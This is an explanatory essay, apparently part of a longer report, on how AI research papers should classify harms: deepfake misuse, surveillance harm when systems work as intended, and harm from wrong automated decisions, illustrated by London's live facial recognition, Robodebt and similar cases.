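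The two cases need different safeguards. NeurIPS asks authors who release a model to attach a licence that states its intended use and limitations. A prominent warning that the model invents faces might well have stopped the officer, who wanted to find the right man. It would not stop the teenager, so preventing abuse like his requires making it harder to commit or more likely to be punished.

### Undressing apps

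Some companies sell apps made solely to undress people in photographs. A customer can upload a picture of a colleague, for example, and get a realistic nude image of her. DeepNude, one of the first of these apps, had more than 95,000 active users in 2019, and Ding and colleagues describe the business today as a multi-million-dollar economy.

This is harm under correct operation for the app's developers, but misuse for the developers of the image generator inside it. An impact statement describes harm from the position of the researchers who wrote the paper, so the image generator's paper would classify this harm as misuse.

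A person who uploads a model variant to Civitai is both a user of one model and the developer of another. One uploader, whose variant depicts an adult performer, explained that he had trained it on explicit images, so its pictures would mostly be explicit. From the perspective of the general model's developer, his adaptation was misuse, but he had also published a new model with its own intended use.

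Lawmakers have the same trouble. Ding and colleagues point out that several American states punish the "creation" of intimate deepfakes without making clear whether the creator is the user who typed the request, the owner of the app or the developer of the model. The EU has focused on the app, with a ban on tools for digitally undressing people that takes effect in the first week of December 2026.

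### The same problem in drug discovery

Under the heading of dual use, NeurIPS refers authors to a 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. They used software that proposes new molecules for medicines and is normally set to avoid toxic ones. As an exercise, they set it to favor toxic molecules instead. The software then proposed many molecules that it predicted to be highly poisonous, including some known chemical weapons.

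The researchers made none of these substances. To cause harm with the list of molecules, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and considerable skill, which gives the authorities further chances to intervene. A sexual deepfake, by contrast, is finished as soon as someone generates the file, so safeguards have to work before then or very soon afterwards.

### What the safeguards achieved

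NeurIPS suggests controlling access, for example by requiring users to agree to a code of conduct first. Evidence from deepfakes suggests that this agreement achieves little unless the developer can also withdraw access.

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular video generators with downloadable weights. Five had licences that prohibit non-consensual intimate images, including Stable Video Diffusion, whose licence devotes two sections to the subject. That model still accounted for 46% of search hits for the ten models in three sexual forums on Reddit, compared with 24% in three ordinary forums. The measure is crude because it covers all sexual content, much of which may be consensual or show invented people. But the licence didn't keep the model out of these communities, and a developer has no practical way to enforce its terms when people run the model on their own computers.

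Rules on hosting sites work somewhat better, if someone enforces them. Hawkins and colleagues found that Hugging Face, which prohibited content about people without their consent, hosted 197 of the deepfake variants in their hand-labelled sample. Civitai, which prohibited sexual images of real people but had no clear rule against models of them, hosted 1,884. The two sites also attract different users, so the rules don't explain the whole difference. Civitai did strictly prohibit photorealistic models of children, and the researchers found none there, but they caution that people share such material in more private places.

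In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Members of the deepfake community organised to save more than 5,000 of these models and re-upload them to Hugging Face. Some of the models stayed online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

A developer has much more power to prevent misuse when it keeps a model on its own servers. DALL-E 2 is an encouraging example, but Grok shows that this power does little good if the developer doesn't use it. X and xAI learned of Grok's misuse on 28 December 2025 but took more than ten days to introduce their main technical restrictions. From 8 January 2026, only paying users could make images through Grok's public account, and xAI tightened its filters at the same time.

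After the restrictions, the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from more than half around the turn of the year to nearly 10% by mid-January, according to samples by the non-profit AI Forensics cited by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. X claimed that violations had fallen by about half, but did not say from what total. Because the payment rule and the new filters were introduced together, it is impossible to tell which contributed more to the drop. In June, the commissioner still considered the complaint unresolved because the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. They refused his recommendation to suspend the image generator until they could, and his office has since used the case to argue for powers to fine companies and issue binding orders.

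Monitoring also depends on the developer keeping the model on its own servers, because it cannot see what people do with copies they have downloaded. xAI used its own servers but still told the commissioner that it had no reliable way to work out how many harmful deepfakes its separate app and website had produced.

Filtering the training data, a safeguard that NeurIPS's code doesn't list, may be more useful to researchers who do want to release their weights. Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images using three terms and got 128 hits for that version, compared with more than 179,000 for its predecessor. There were 186 sexual variants of Stable Diffusion 2, compared with 37,075 of its predecessor.

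These figures overstate the filter's effect, though. The number of sexual variants per 100 ordinary ones fell from 49 for the first version to 20 for the new one. These ratios imply that ordinary variants also fell, from about 76,000 to fewer than 1,000. Users had largely abandoned the new version, some of them because of the filter, and they could still download the old one. Stability AI then appears to have resumed training on sexual material for its next major model, and sexual use returned.

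Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards can still be useful after one unsafe model has been released. They compare deepfakes to film piracy, where removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could still find the copies. The comparison is imperfect because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while a nude deepfake of a classmate has no legal version. But they note that many abusers are teenagers with little technical skill, and extra effort seems likely to deter at least some of them. It is less clear whether a single paper changes what abusers can already do.

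Researchers who develop a generator can also publish a tool that detects its output, or build in a watermark, a hidden signal that marks an image as artificial. Hawkins and colleagues warn that users may be able to strip the watermark from a model they run themselves. Detection could help a bank that doubts a customer's voice, or a newspaper with a suspicious video of a minister. It helps victims of sexual deepfakes much less. The early face-swaps were often obviously fake but, as Ding and colleagues point out, still greatly harmed the women in them.

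## Harm when a system works as intended: the case of surveillance

Unlike harm from most deepfakes, harm under correct operation often occurs without anyone breaking a rule or the victim noticing that something is wrong. Suppose a shopping centre buys software that follows each visitor from camera to camera and records which shops they enter. The software works without mistakes and gives the shopping centre useful figures, as the vendor promised. The visitors lose some privacy, but they had no part in the sale and may never hear of it.

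Developers mostly learn about problems from dissatisfied customers and tests of error rates. A shopping centre that tracks its visitors has no reason to complain when the software works, and researchers hope to publish lower error rates, even though the software then loses track of fewer visitors. People can also lose money or freedom when a system works correctly. A landlord whose software correctly predicts which tenants would pay more can raise their rents, and a government that can recognise everyone at a demonstration can arrest the organisers.

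### How technical descriptions hide people

Computer vision researchers, who develop software to interpret images and video, tend to describe their work by its technical task. One of the most common tasks is object detection, which means finding and labelling things in an image, including people. If a paper gives its intended use as "detecting objects in video", police who use the method to follow a man through a railway station are using it as intended. His loss of privacy is harm under correct operation, but the authors could easily miss it because their description doesn't mention people.

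*The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of papers that refer to people as objects. One paper's definition of "objects" covers both the things people handle and human body parts. Another, on a surveillance system for vehicles, animals and people, uses "moving object" for all three. A third, on classifying objects, does not mention humans in its text, but tiny print in its first figure lists "person", "people" and "person sitting" among the classes.

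Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, said that calling people "objects" is "dehumanizing people quite literally" in an interview for 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*. She thinks the word makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences for people. There is also an innocent explanation, since the same method often works on cars, dogs and pedestrians, so a general word is accurate. Either way, the word makes the harm easier to overlook. Authors can check for this by looking at what their test data shows. If the "objects" are mostly shoppers, authors should consider what happens to shoppers.

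### From papers to surveillance patents

Kalluri and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Nature* in 2025. They analysed more than 19,000 papers published between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, the field's leading conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cite the conference's papers. They define surveillance very broadly, as gathering, extracting or attending to data that can be connected to other people.

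Researchers read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand, line by line, including the figures. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study (2025), 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. The 2023 preprint breaks these shares down by kind of data.

| Data extracted about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts, most often faces | 35% | 27% |
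| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal traces, such as tastes or social status | 1% | 5% |
| **Total** | **90%** | **86%** |

Only two of the 200 documents dealt solely with non-human data. The remaining 22 used terms such as "images" or "objects" without making clear whether these included people.

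For the full collection, the researchers used a computer search to identify surveillance patents, counting any that contained at least one word from a list of surveillance terms. The number of papers linked to such patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

Part of that rise comes from patents citing more computer vision papers overall. In the preprint, the number of papers that any patent cited grew from 664 in the 1990s to 2,327 in the 2010s, and the share of them linked to surveillance patents grew from 50% to 79%. If the share had stayed at 50%, the number linked to surveillance would still have grown to about three and a half times its earlier level. The shift towards surveillance accounts for the rest, which is the smaller part of the increase.

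Research linked to surveillance comes from many institutions, not only a few specialised laboratories. The preprint found that at 74% of institutions with at least ten papers cited by patents, most of those papers were linked to surveillance patents. Abeba Birhane, one of the lead researchers, works at Trinity College Dublin, which lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions that produced the most such research. The United States and China produce far more of it than any other country.

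The researchers also compared paper titles and found that words such as "shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, and "semantic", "action" and "person" of the 2010s. Since "person" is a more open description than "shape", the titles suggest the opposite of Birhane's claim that the field has "increasingly adapted to obfuscate" surveillance. In the preprint, the researchers give examples of obfuscation that they noticed as they read, but no count by decade. The examples are therefore evidence that some authors hide people behind technical words, but not that the habit is growing.

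### What a patent citation shows about use

A patent may cite a paper because the invention depends on the paper's method, or only because the paper is useful background. Kalluri and colleagues took the citations from an existing dataset. In a manual check, more than 99% of the dataset's links were genuine, but it contained only 78% of the citations it should have, so the count is too low.

The bigger uncertainty is whether anyone built the invention, since companies patent many ideas that they never turn into products. One word is enough for a patent to count as a surveillance patent, so the count includes patents that mention surveillance only once in a long list of possible uses. The count can also leave out real uses, because a police force or an intelligence agency can use published research without anyone filing a patent.

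In a commentary published with the *Nature* paper, Jathan Sadowski writes that the paper reveals an "intimate relationship" between academic research and surveillance by armies, police forces and companies. The patents are good evidence of what companies hoped to do, but much weaker evidence of what armies and police forces did.

Kalluri and colleagues counted uses that the documents themselves report, so surveillance is often an intended use for the patent holder. This undermines the defence, sometimes made by researchers, that surveillance is misuse of neutral technology by bad actors. Researchers whose paper a patent cites may have intended something else, and how much they should have to disclose about surveillance uses is a separate dispute.

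### Why another study put the share below 10%

Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) got a very different result in *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They examined about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 and classed about 14,000 of them, or 5.5%, as research on visual surveillance. The share hardly changed over the five years.

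They trained a model to pick out the tasks named in each paper's title and abstract. They then counted papers on six tasks:

- recognising faces
- recognising the same person on different cameras, known as person re-identification
- recognising actions, such as running
- recognising emotions
- counting crowds
- detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system

They left out general tasks such as image denoising, which can clean up grainy wedding photographs as well as security footage. They also left out vehicle tracking and vague terms such as "video surveillance". Including the vague terms would have raised the share to just under 7%.

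Kalluri and colleagues would count a paper on software that labels every part of a street scene, because streets are places that people use, while Acharya and colleagues would leave it out because the task is general. Roughly half of the computer vision papers in 2019 named one of the common general tasks, so the choice of whether to count such papers probably explains much of the gap between their results.

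The samples also differ. Kalluri and colleagues hand-coded only papers cited by at least one patent, all from one elite conference. Papers cited by patents are more likely than others to have a commercial use, and many commercial uses involve people. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to computer vision as a whole.

The CSET figure seems too low as a measure of how much research helps surveillance. Acharya and colleagues themselves discuss the most-cited re-identification paper of 2019, in which researchers tracked people across six cameras in a supermarket. The researchers credited most of the recent progress to general methods for training neural networks, which the 5.5% leaves out. But the broad definition also includes software that helps driverless cars avoid pedestrians, which few people would object to. The CSET figure is best read as a measure of how many papers address tasks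 typical of surveillance, and the broader figure as a measure of how many patented papers handle data about people.

Acharya and colleagues caution that publication counts cannot measure a country's ability to carry out surveillance. That ability also depends on how many cameras the country has, whether its government can collect and interpret the data, and whether its laws and institutions restrain the people conducting the surveillance.

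### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to look for wanted and missing people. Cameras scan the faces of everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist. If it finds a match, nearby officers can stop the person. If it doesn't, the system immediately deletes the biometric measurements of the face.

In 2025, the force scanned more than 3.5 million faces and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. That is about three arrests for every 10,000 faces. The other 9,997 people lost a little privacy, without being asked for their consent, so that the police could find those three.

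London's police are using live facial recognition in more places. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, they mounted cameras on lampposts and other street fixtures. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that they then planned to do the same in Soho and the West End. In October 2026, Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported plans for permanent cameras from December on Oxford Street, one of the city's busiest shopping streets. A hundred officers are also testing handheld scanners. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, objects that the scanners permit "intrusive scans of people's faces without their consent".

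The police have a serious case for live facial recognition. In the year to September 2025, it led to 962 arrests, more than a quarter of them for involvement in violence against women and girls, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). In Croydon, officers made 173 arrests from about 470,000 scans. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert there and no wrongful arrests.

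The commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing "will fail" if it cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals. The arrest figures don't show how many of the suspects the police would have found anyway. Even so, it is a real benefit if a man wanted for rape is in custody months earlier.

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in court with Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom officers had stopped after the software mistook him for his brother. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), they argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom to use the cameras, and in practice let them cover large parts of London. Their legal argument was not about errors, even though Thompson had been misidentified.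 Carlo also warned of a "chilling effect", in which people avoid protests because the police might identify them there.

The court rejected the challenge in April 2026. The policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person is likely to appear. Before each deployment, officers must assess whether it is proportionate, including whether it might deter people from lawful protest. The judges found these limits clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

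The judges did not decide whether live facial recognition is good for London. Carlo and Thompson accepted that the police may use it in principle, and they did not argue that the policy's intrusions outweigh its benefits. In *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Page (2026) notes that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. In *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, Starkey (2026) reports that an appeal was expected.

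### Why better accuracy does not settle the complaint

The Metropolitan Police stresses how rarely its live facial recognition system is wrong. *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year, from more than three million faces. Even with no false alerts, the police would still scan all those faces and choose where to scan and whom to put on the watchlist.

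A facial recognition system that makes no errors finds whoever the police put on its watchlist, whether that is a violent offender or someone who organised an unlawful march. A person who stays away from a protest for fear that cameras will recognise her has not misunderstood the technology, and she has more reason to stay away if it becomes more accurate.

Accuracy can increase the harm from surveillance because it makes expansion easier to carry out and defend. A system that wrongly flagged hundreds of people a day would waste officers' time and soon lose public support. After a report put the false alert rate at 0.0003%, the police force said it would be "building on its success" with more deployments each week, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

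Limits on where the police put cameras, whom they look for and how long they keep data address the complaint. The London policy already includes some of these limits. However, it is the force's own policy, so the force can rewrite it, subject to the courts. Big Brother Watch has called on the force to stop using the cameras until Parliament passes a law.

William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, also wants legislation. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he writes that live facial recognition and similar tools "conflict directly with fundamental human rights", including privacy and peaceful assembly. He thinks the police could still make good use of them under a law with effective safeguards. He welcomed the government's plans for such a law in November 2026, but said they lacked detail on how to measure necessity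 and proportionality, and on whether the new oversight body would have enough resources.

The evidence for a chilling effect in London is thin. The court excluded much of Carlo's evidence or gave it no weight, because it was opinion and she had acted as an advocate. A laboratory experiment suggests that being watched can affect people in ways they don't control, even when nothing goes wrong. *Big brother* (Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert, 2024) compared 24 people monitored on CCTV with 30 who were not, using a technique that delays the moment when a person becomes aware of an image. The monitored group became aware of faces faster. The experiment was small, and it did not test whether surveillance deters people from joining a march.

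### Uses that are wrong however well the system works

Most conference rules ask authors to weigh harms against benefits, but a few treat certain uses as wrong in themselves. NeurIPS tells researchers in its code of ethics that surveillance should not be used "to predict protected categories", such as race or religion, or in any way that endangers individual well-being. It also tells them to consult local law before collecting or analysing bulk surveillance data.

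The surveillance clause is weaker than the code's ban on research meant to make weapons more lethal, because it has no sentence about rejecting papers. A separate clause strongly discourages work that "could be used" to deny people privacy, free speech or liberty. Read literally, that clause would cover much of computer vision, so it gives authors little help in deciding which projects to drop.

The EU's AI Act is more specific. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), another of the largest AI conferences, tells authors to comply with the Act where it applies. In ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines, the organisers list the systems that it bans, including those that:

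- rate people by their social behaviour or personality, so that they suffer detrimental treatment
- predict from someone's personality whether they will commit a crime
- build face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data
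- collect biometric information in public in real time for law enforcement, except in very limited circumstances

The other two items on ICML's list concern systems that manipulate people or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

None of the items on surveillance has an exception for accurate systems. An employer may not install a camera that detects employees' moods, even if it is always correct. A police force in Paris or Berlin that wanted to copy London's cameras would have to show that its use of them fell within the exceptions, no matter how few false alerts it expected.

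These bans depend on the setting as well as the technology. Emotion recognition is one of the six tasks that Acharya and colleagues counted, and a researcher who improves it may have a medical use in mind. A school that bought the same software to detect boredom in pupils would break the law. If an author describes the intended use only as "classifying facial expressions", readers cannot tell which of these uses the paper is meant to support.

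### Finding more oil

Harm under correct operation is just as easy to miss outside surveillance. Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and study the echoes to work out where oil might lie. Suppose researchers train a model that analyzes these echoes better than existing software. An oil company uses it as intended, finds a new field and sells the oil. Burning the oil adds to global warming, which harms farmers who have never heard of the company or the model.

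NeurIPS asks researchers to consider whether their work will damage the environment, for example by "promoting fossil fuel extraction", but does not prohibit such work. A more accurate model would help an oil company find more oil and so increase the harm, although it would also spare the company some useless drilling. The same model might also help engineers find rock in which to store carbon dioxide. If researchers describe their work only as "segmenting seismic images", readers won't learn about either use.

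## Harm from incorrect outputs: the case of automated decisions

Greater accuracy helps reduce harm from incorrect outputs. But a wrong result rarely causes harm by itself. Usually, a person or an office has to act on it, and everyone who could have caught the mistake has to miss it or find it too late.

In 2018, a 75-year-old man named Chris Robinson applied for a flat in a senior living community in California. TransUnion's screening software rated him a high risk because it had confused him with a man of the same name in Texas who had a conviction for littering. Robinson lost the flat and his application fee, and the correction came too late, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). If someone at the community had asked him whether he had ever lived in Texas, he might well have got the flat. A class action later ended in an $11.5 million settlement.

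Wrong automated decisions can take years to correct. In Michigan, a program called MiDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him, as Raji, Kumar and colleagues recount in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022).

### Why most of the people a detector flags can be innocent

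Suppose a benefits office receives a million claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and buys software to detect the fraud. The software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **990,000** | **1,000,000** |

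About 85% of the people the system flags (49,500 out of 58,500) are innocent. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 99 to 1, so a small error rate on honest claims produces far more flags than a high detection rate on fraudulent ones.

The software classifies 949,500 of the million claims correctly, so its developers could truthfully report 95% accuracy. That figure doesn't show that most of the flags are wrong, and software that never flagged anyone would score higher, at 99%.

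Even the two separate rates are not enough without the share of claims that are fraudulent. Call that share p, the share of frauds caught c, and the share of honest claims flagged f. The innocent share of the people flagged is then

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

If the researchers had tested the software on data that was half fraudulent, only about 5% of the flagged claims would have been honest. At the benefits office, where 1% of claims are fraudulent, 85% of the claims the same software flags are honest. To reduce that share to 50%, the developers would have to cut the error rate on honest claims from 5% to about 0.9%.

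Authors may not know how common fraud will be wherever someone uses their method, but they can work through an example with a plausible rate. NeurIPS does not ask for such an example, though its checklist asks for error bars, which show how much a measured result might vary by chance. Readers who saw very narrow error bars around 95% would still not know about the 49,500 people.

The harm to those people depends on how the office responds. If a clerk phones to ask for a payslip, they lose ten minutes, but if the office stops their payments automatically, some of them can't pay the rent.

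In 2014, the BBC found that some international students had paid or persuaded others to sit their English language exams for them. The testing company, ETS, checked recordings with voice recognition and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as "invalid" and another 39% as "questionable". The British Home Office responded harshly, and began cancelling the visas of people with "invalid" tests before it had any expert opinion on the voice evidence.

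Experts for the two sides later estimated error rates ranging from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,200 of them were wrong. About 12,500 people appealed against their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, but Raji and colleagues note that only a fraction of those won by disproving the cheating allegation. The appeals are therefore weak evidence of how many students were innocent.

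### Errors that fall more heavily on some groups

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a tenth of the honest claimants in the example are recent immigrants, whose records are patchier. The software could wrongly flag 14% of them and 4% of the other honest claimants, and the overall rate would still be 5%. The recent immigrants would be three and a half times as likely as the others to be falsely accused.

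NeurIPS lists decisions that "unfairly impact specific groups" among its examples of negative impacts. An Australian Senate committee describes a well-known case in *Automated decision-making*. Amazon developed a tool to rank job applicants and trained it on past CVs, most of them from men. The tool learned to prefer men for technical jobs.

The committee heard opposing views on whether such bias is easier to correct in software than in people. Anton van den Hengel, a professor, argued that it is, because anyone can test how biased a machine is. A research centre on automated decisions replied, in effect, that measuring bias doesn't remove it, and that controlling it in the outputs had not yet proved effective. Both points seem right. Researchers can run the same case through a program twice with different names, which they can hardly do with a judge, but they can't learn from the test how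 to fix any bias they find.

### Wrong face matches

Police searches with face recognition have the same problem as the fraud detector, in a more extreme form. Suppose officers compare a picture of a burglar with ten million photographs, and the software wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people's faces. The search will produce about ten wrong matches and at most one correct match, or none if the burglar isn't in the database.

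The wrong matches will also look like the burglar, because the software picked them for their resemblance to him. A shopkeeper who sees one of these photographs may therefore identify the wrong man, and the officers may mistake this for independent confirmation.

Police have wrongly arrested people, including Robert Williams, an American, after false face recognition matches. Face recognition software is AI, since it learns from examples, but officers still decide which images to search with, whom to arrest and what else to check first. Las Vegas police used "non-suitable" pictures in almost half of their searches in one year, and other forces have uploaded sketches and photographs of celebrities. If the developers meant the software only for clear photographs, an arrest that follows from a sketch arguably involves both misuse and an incorrect output.

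Companies that sell automated systems can make incorrect outputs more likely through the settings they promote. In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning organisation, used Amazon's face recognition service to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default setting, the service falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold to 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, the advice to raise them was hard to find in its manuals, and at least one police customer said it hadn't known about that advice.

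### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Many offices require a person to review automated decisions, which helps only if the reviewer has the means and authority to disagree. In 2011, Idaho began developing a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities under Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. The developers had to discard two-thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense, and fitted the formula to the rest.

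When people's allowances suddenly fell, the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret, until a court ordered its disclosure. The staff who heard appeals did not help. Their attitude, according to an account quoted by Raji and colleagues, was that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise."

Reviewers can do better when they can see the grounds for a recommendation. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined 188 Californian debt cases in which a court had ruled against someone by default. People working without AI had made many mistakes in these cases. Defects in 32% of them required an amendment, 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment, and 4% should have ended in no judgment.

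The researchers then built an assistant that checks a case file and cites the passages behind each recommendation. In a simulation of the court's work, it raised reviewers' accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by more than a quarter. Its recommendations were about equally accurate whatever race or gender the defendant's name suggested. Staff in a busy courthouse may review cases less carefully than people in a study, but they would have citations to check, which Idaho's reviewers lacked.

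### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits. Unless she can explain the difference, the department decides that she owes it money.

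The economist Peter Whiteford warned about income averaging in 2017. He recalls in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, records that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking money from bank accounts, tax refunds and later benefits.

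Robodebt was barely AI. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the official inquiry described it as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) point out in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that a machine-learning system's errors can be hard to foresee, whereas Robodebt's rule was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable.

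The errors lasted for more than four years because one check after another failed. In the system's online phase, no official meaningfully reviewed a debt before the notice went out. Recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier, and those who had thrown their payslips away had little other evidence.

People who did appeal could win, as the tribunal that hears such cases repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The government continued the practice despite these decisions and legal advice that it was unlawful. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) notes that successful appeals cancelled individual debts while the system kept issuing new ones to people who never contested them.

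Some officials also misled the people who might have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, finds that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department in 2015 while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet. The other misled the Ombudsman in 2017 during an investigation of the scheme. The commission cleared four other people.

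The courts changed their view of the scheme as this evidence came out. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge saw little proof that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to think it was a "stuff-up". He approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. After the official inquiry, the victims added a claim for misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless abuse of official power, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further A$475 million.

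That settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a relative's death, because many documented deaths are connected to the debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, victims who asked for an individual assessment should start to receive their money in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the scheme began.

### Software that correctly computes an unlawful rule

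The fault in Robodebt was in the rule, so a tester who compared the software only with its specification could have passed it. This makes the case hard to classify. If the output is the averaged income, it was correct and people suffered harm under correct operation.

The department's notices told people that they owed a particular sum, not just what their average income was, and for many people with irregular work that claim was false. A system that correctly calculated what each person owed would not have sent those notices. The official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, also concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. Most of the harm therefore counts as harm from incorrect outputs. In general, it seems best to judge an output by what the recipient will take it to mean, because that is what people act on.

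Some of the debts don't fit this answer. A man who earned the same wage all year had an average equal to his real pay, so his notice could have stated the correct amount. Under the court's 2021 declarations, his debt was still invalid if the government had relied on averaging without other evidence that his pay was steady. Better accuracy would not have helped him, so this is harm under correct operation.

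The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists among 30 disputes over government benefits, involved both harm from incorrect outputs and harm under correct operation. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over it in 2021. A risk model that learned from earlier applications helped select which ones officials would check, but officials made the accusations. A wrong suspicion of fraud is an incorrect output. Officials also demanded that some parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small paperwork mistake. Software that calculated such a repayment correctly would have been working as the authority intended.

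Researchers and agencies need different checks for harm from incorrect outputs and harm under correct operation. Testing Robodebt against a sample of real payslips would have exposed the false debts, but a lawyer would have had to read the rule to find that the accurate debts also lacked legal evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, explain them in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also suggested a public body to audit automated decisions.

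### The argument that AI ethics takes working systems for granted

Raji and colleagues think that debates about AI ethics too often skip whether the product works at all. Work on fairness often tries to balance fairness against accuracy, which presumes that the system is accurate without fairness constraints. People who fear misuse presume that the tool will work well for the criminal. The researchers argue that people can weigh a working product's benefits against its harms, but that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh and should not be on the market.

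They also see a practical advantage in asking. American law on algorithmic fairness is largely unsettled, but courts and regulators have long dealt with defective and falsely advertised products. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can act against a misleading claim without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Product liability was less promising when they wrote, because no court had yet found a software maker liable for a defective product.

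This criticism applies only partly to the conference categories, because one of the three covers systems that give wrong results. It applies more to the examples NeurIPS lists with them, which include disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, unfair decisions, privacy and security, but not a product that simply doesn't work.

Raji and colleagues' evidence is 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm, selected from a database of more than 800. The individual cases are convincing and can show how systems fail. But because they were selected for failure, they can't show how often systems fail, so they don't establish the paper's broader claim that "many" deployed products do not work.

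AI has improved greatly since 2022. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which he had produced with the help of an AI model. Nobody can now reasonably presume that AI in general doesn't work. How much of the argument still holds depends on the kind of failure, and the table lists four kinds taken from Raji and colleagues.

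| Kind of failure | Example | Would a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | Predicting from a face whether someone is a criminal | No, because the face doesn't contain the answer |
| Engineering failure | Idaho's formula, fitted to unreliable records | Only if someone has it check the records and acts on what it finds |
| Failure after deployment | A search engine that presented what *not* to do during a seizure as advice | Probably, in most cases |
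| Communication failure | Face recognition promoted with settings too low for police work | No |

Raji and colleagues also consider predictive policing practically impossible, because there are no accurate records of where all crimes happen. A better model would predict the flawed police records more closely. Advances in AI would not have fixed Robodebt either, because it needed a different rule. Stronger models also make exaggerated claims easier to believe. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), a forerunner of the 2026 experts' report, reproduced the same classification for general-purpose AI and warned that unrealistic expectations lead people to rely on it too much.

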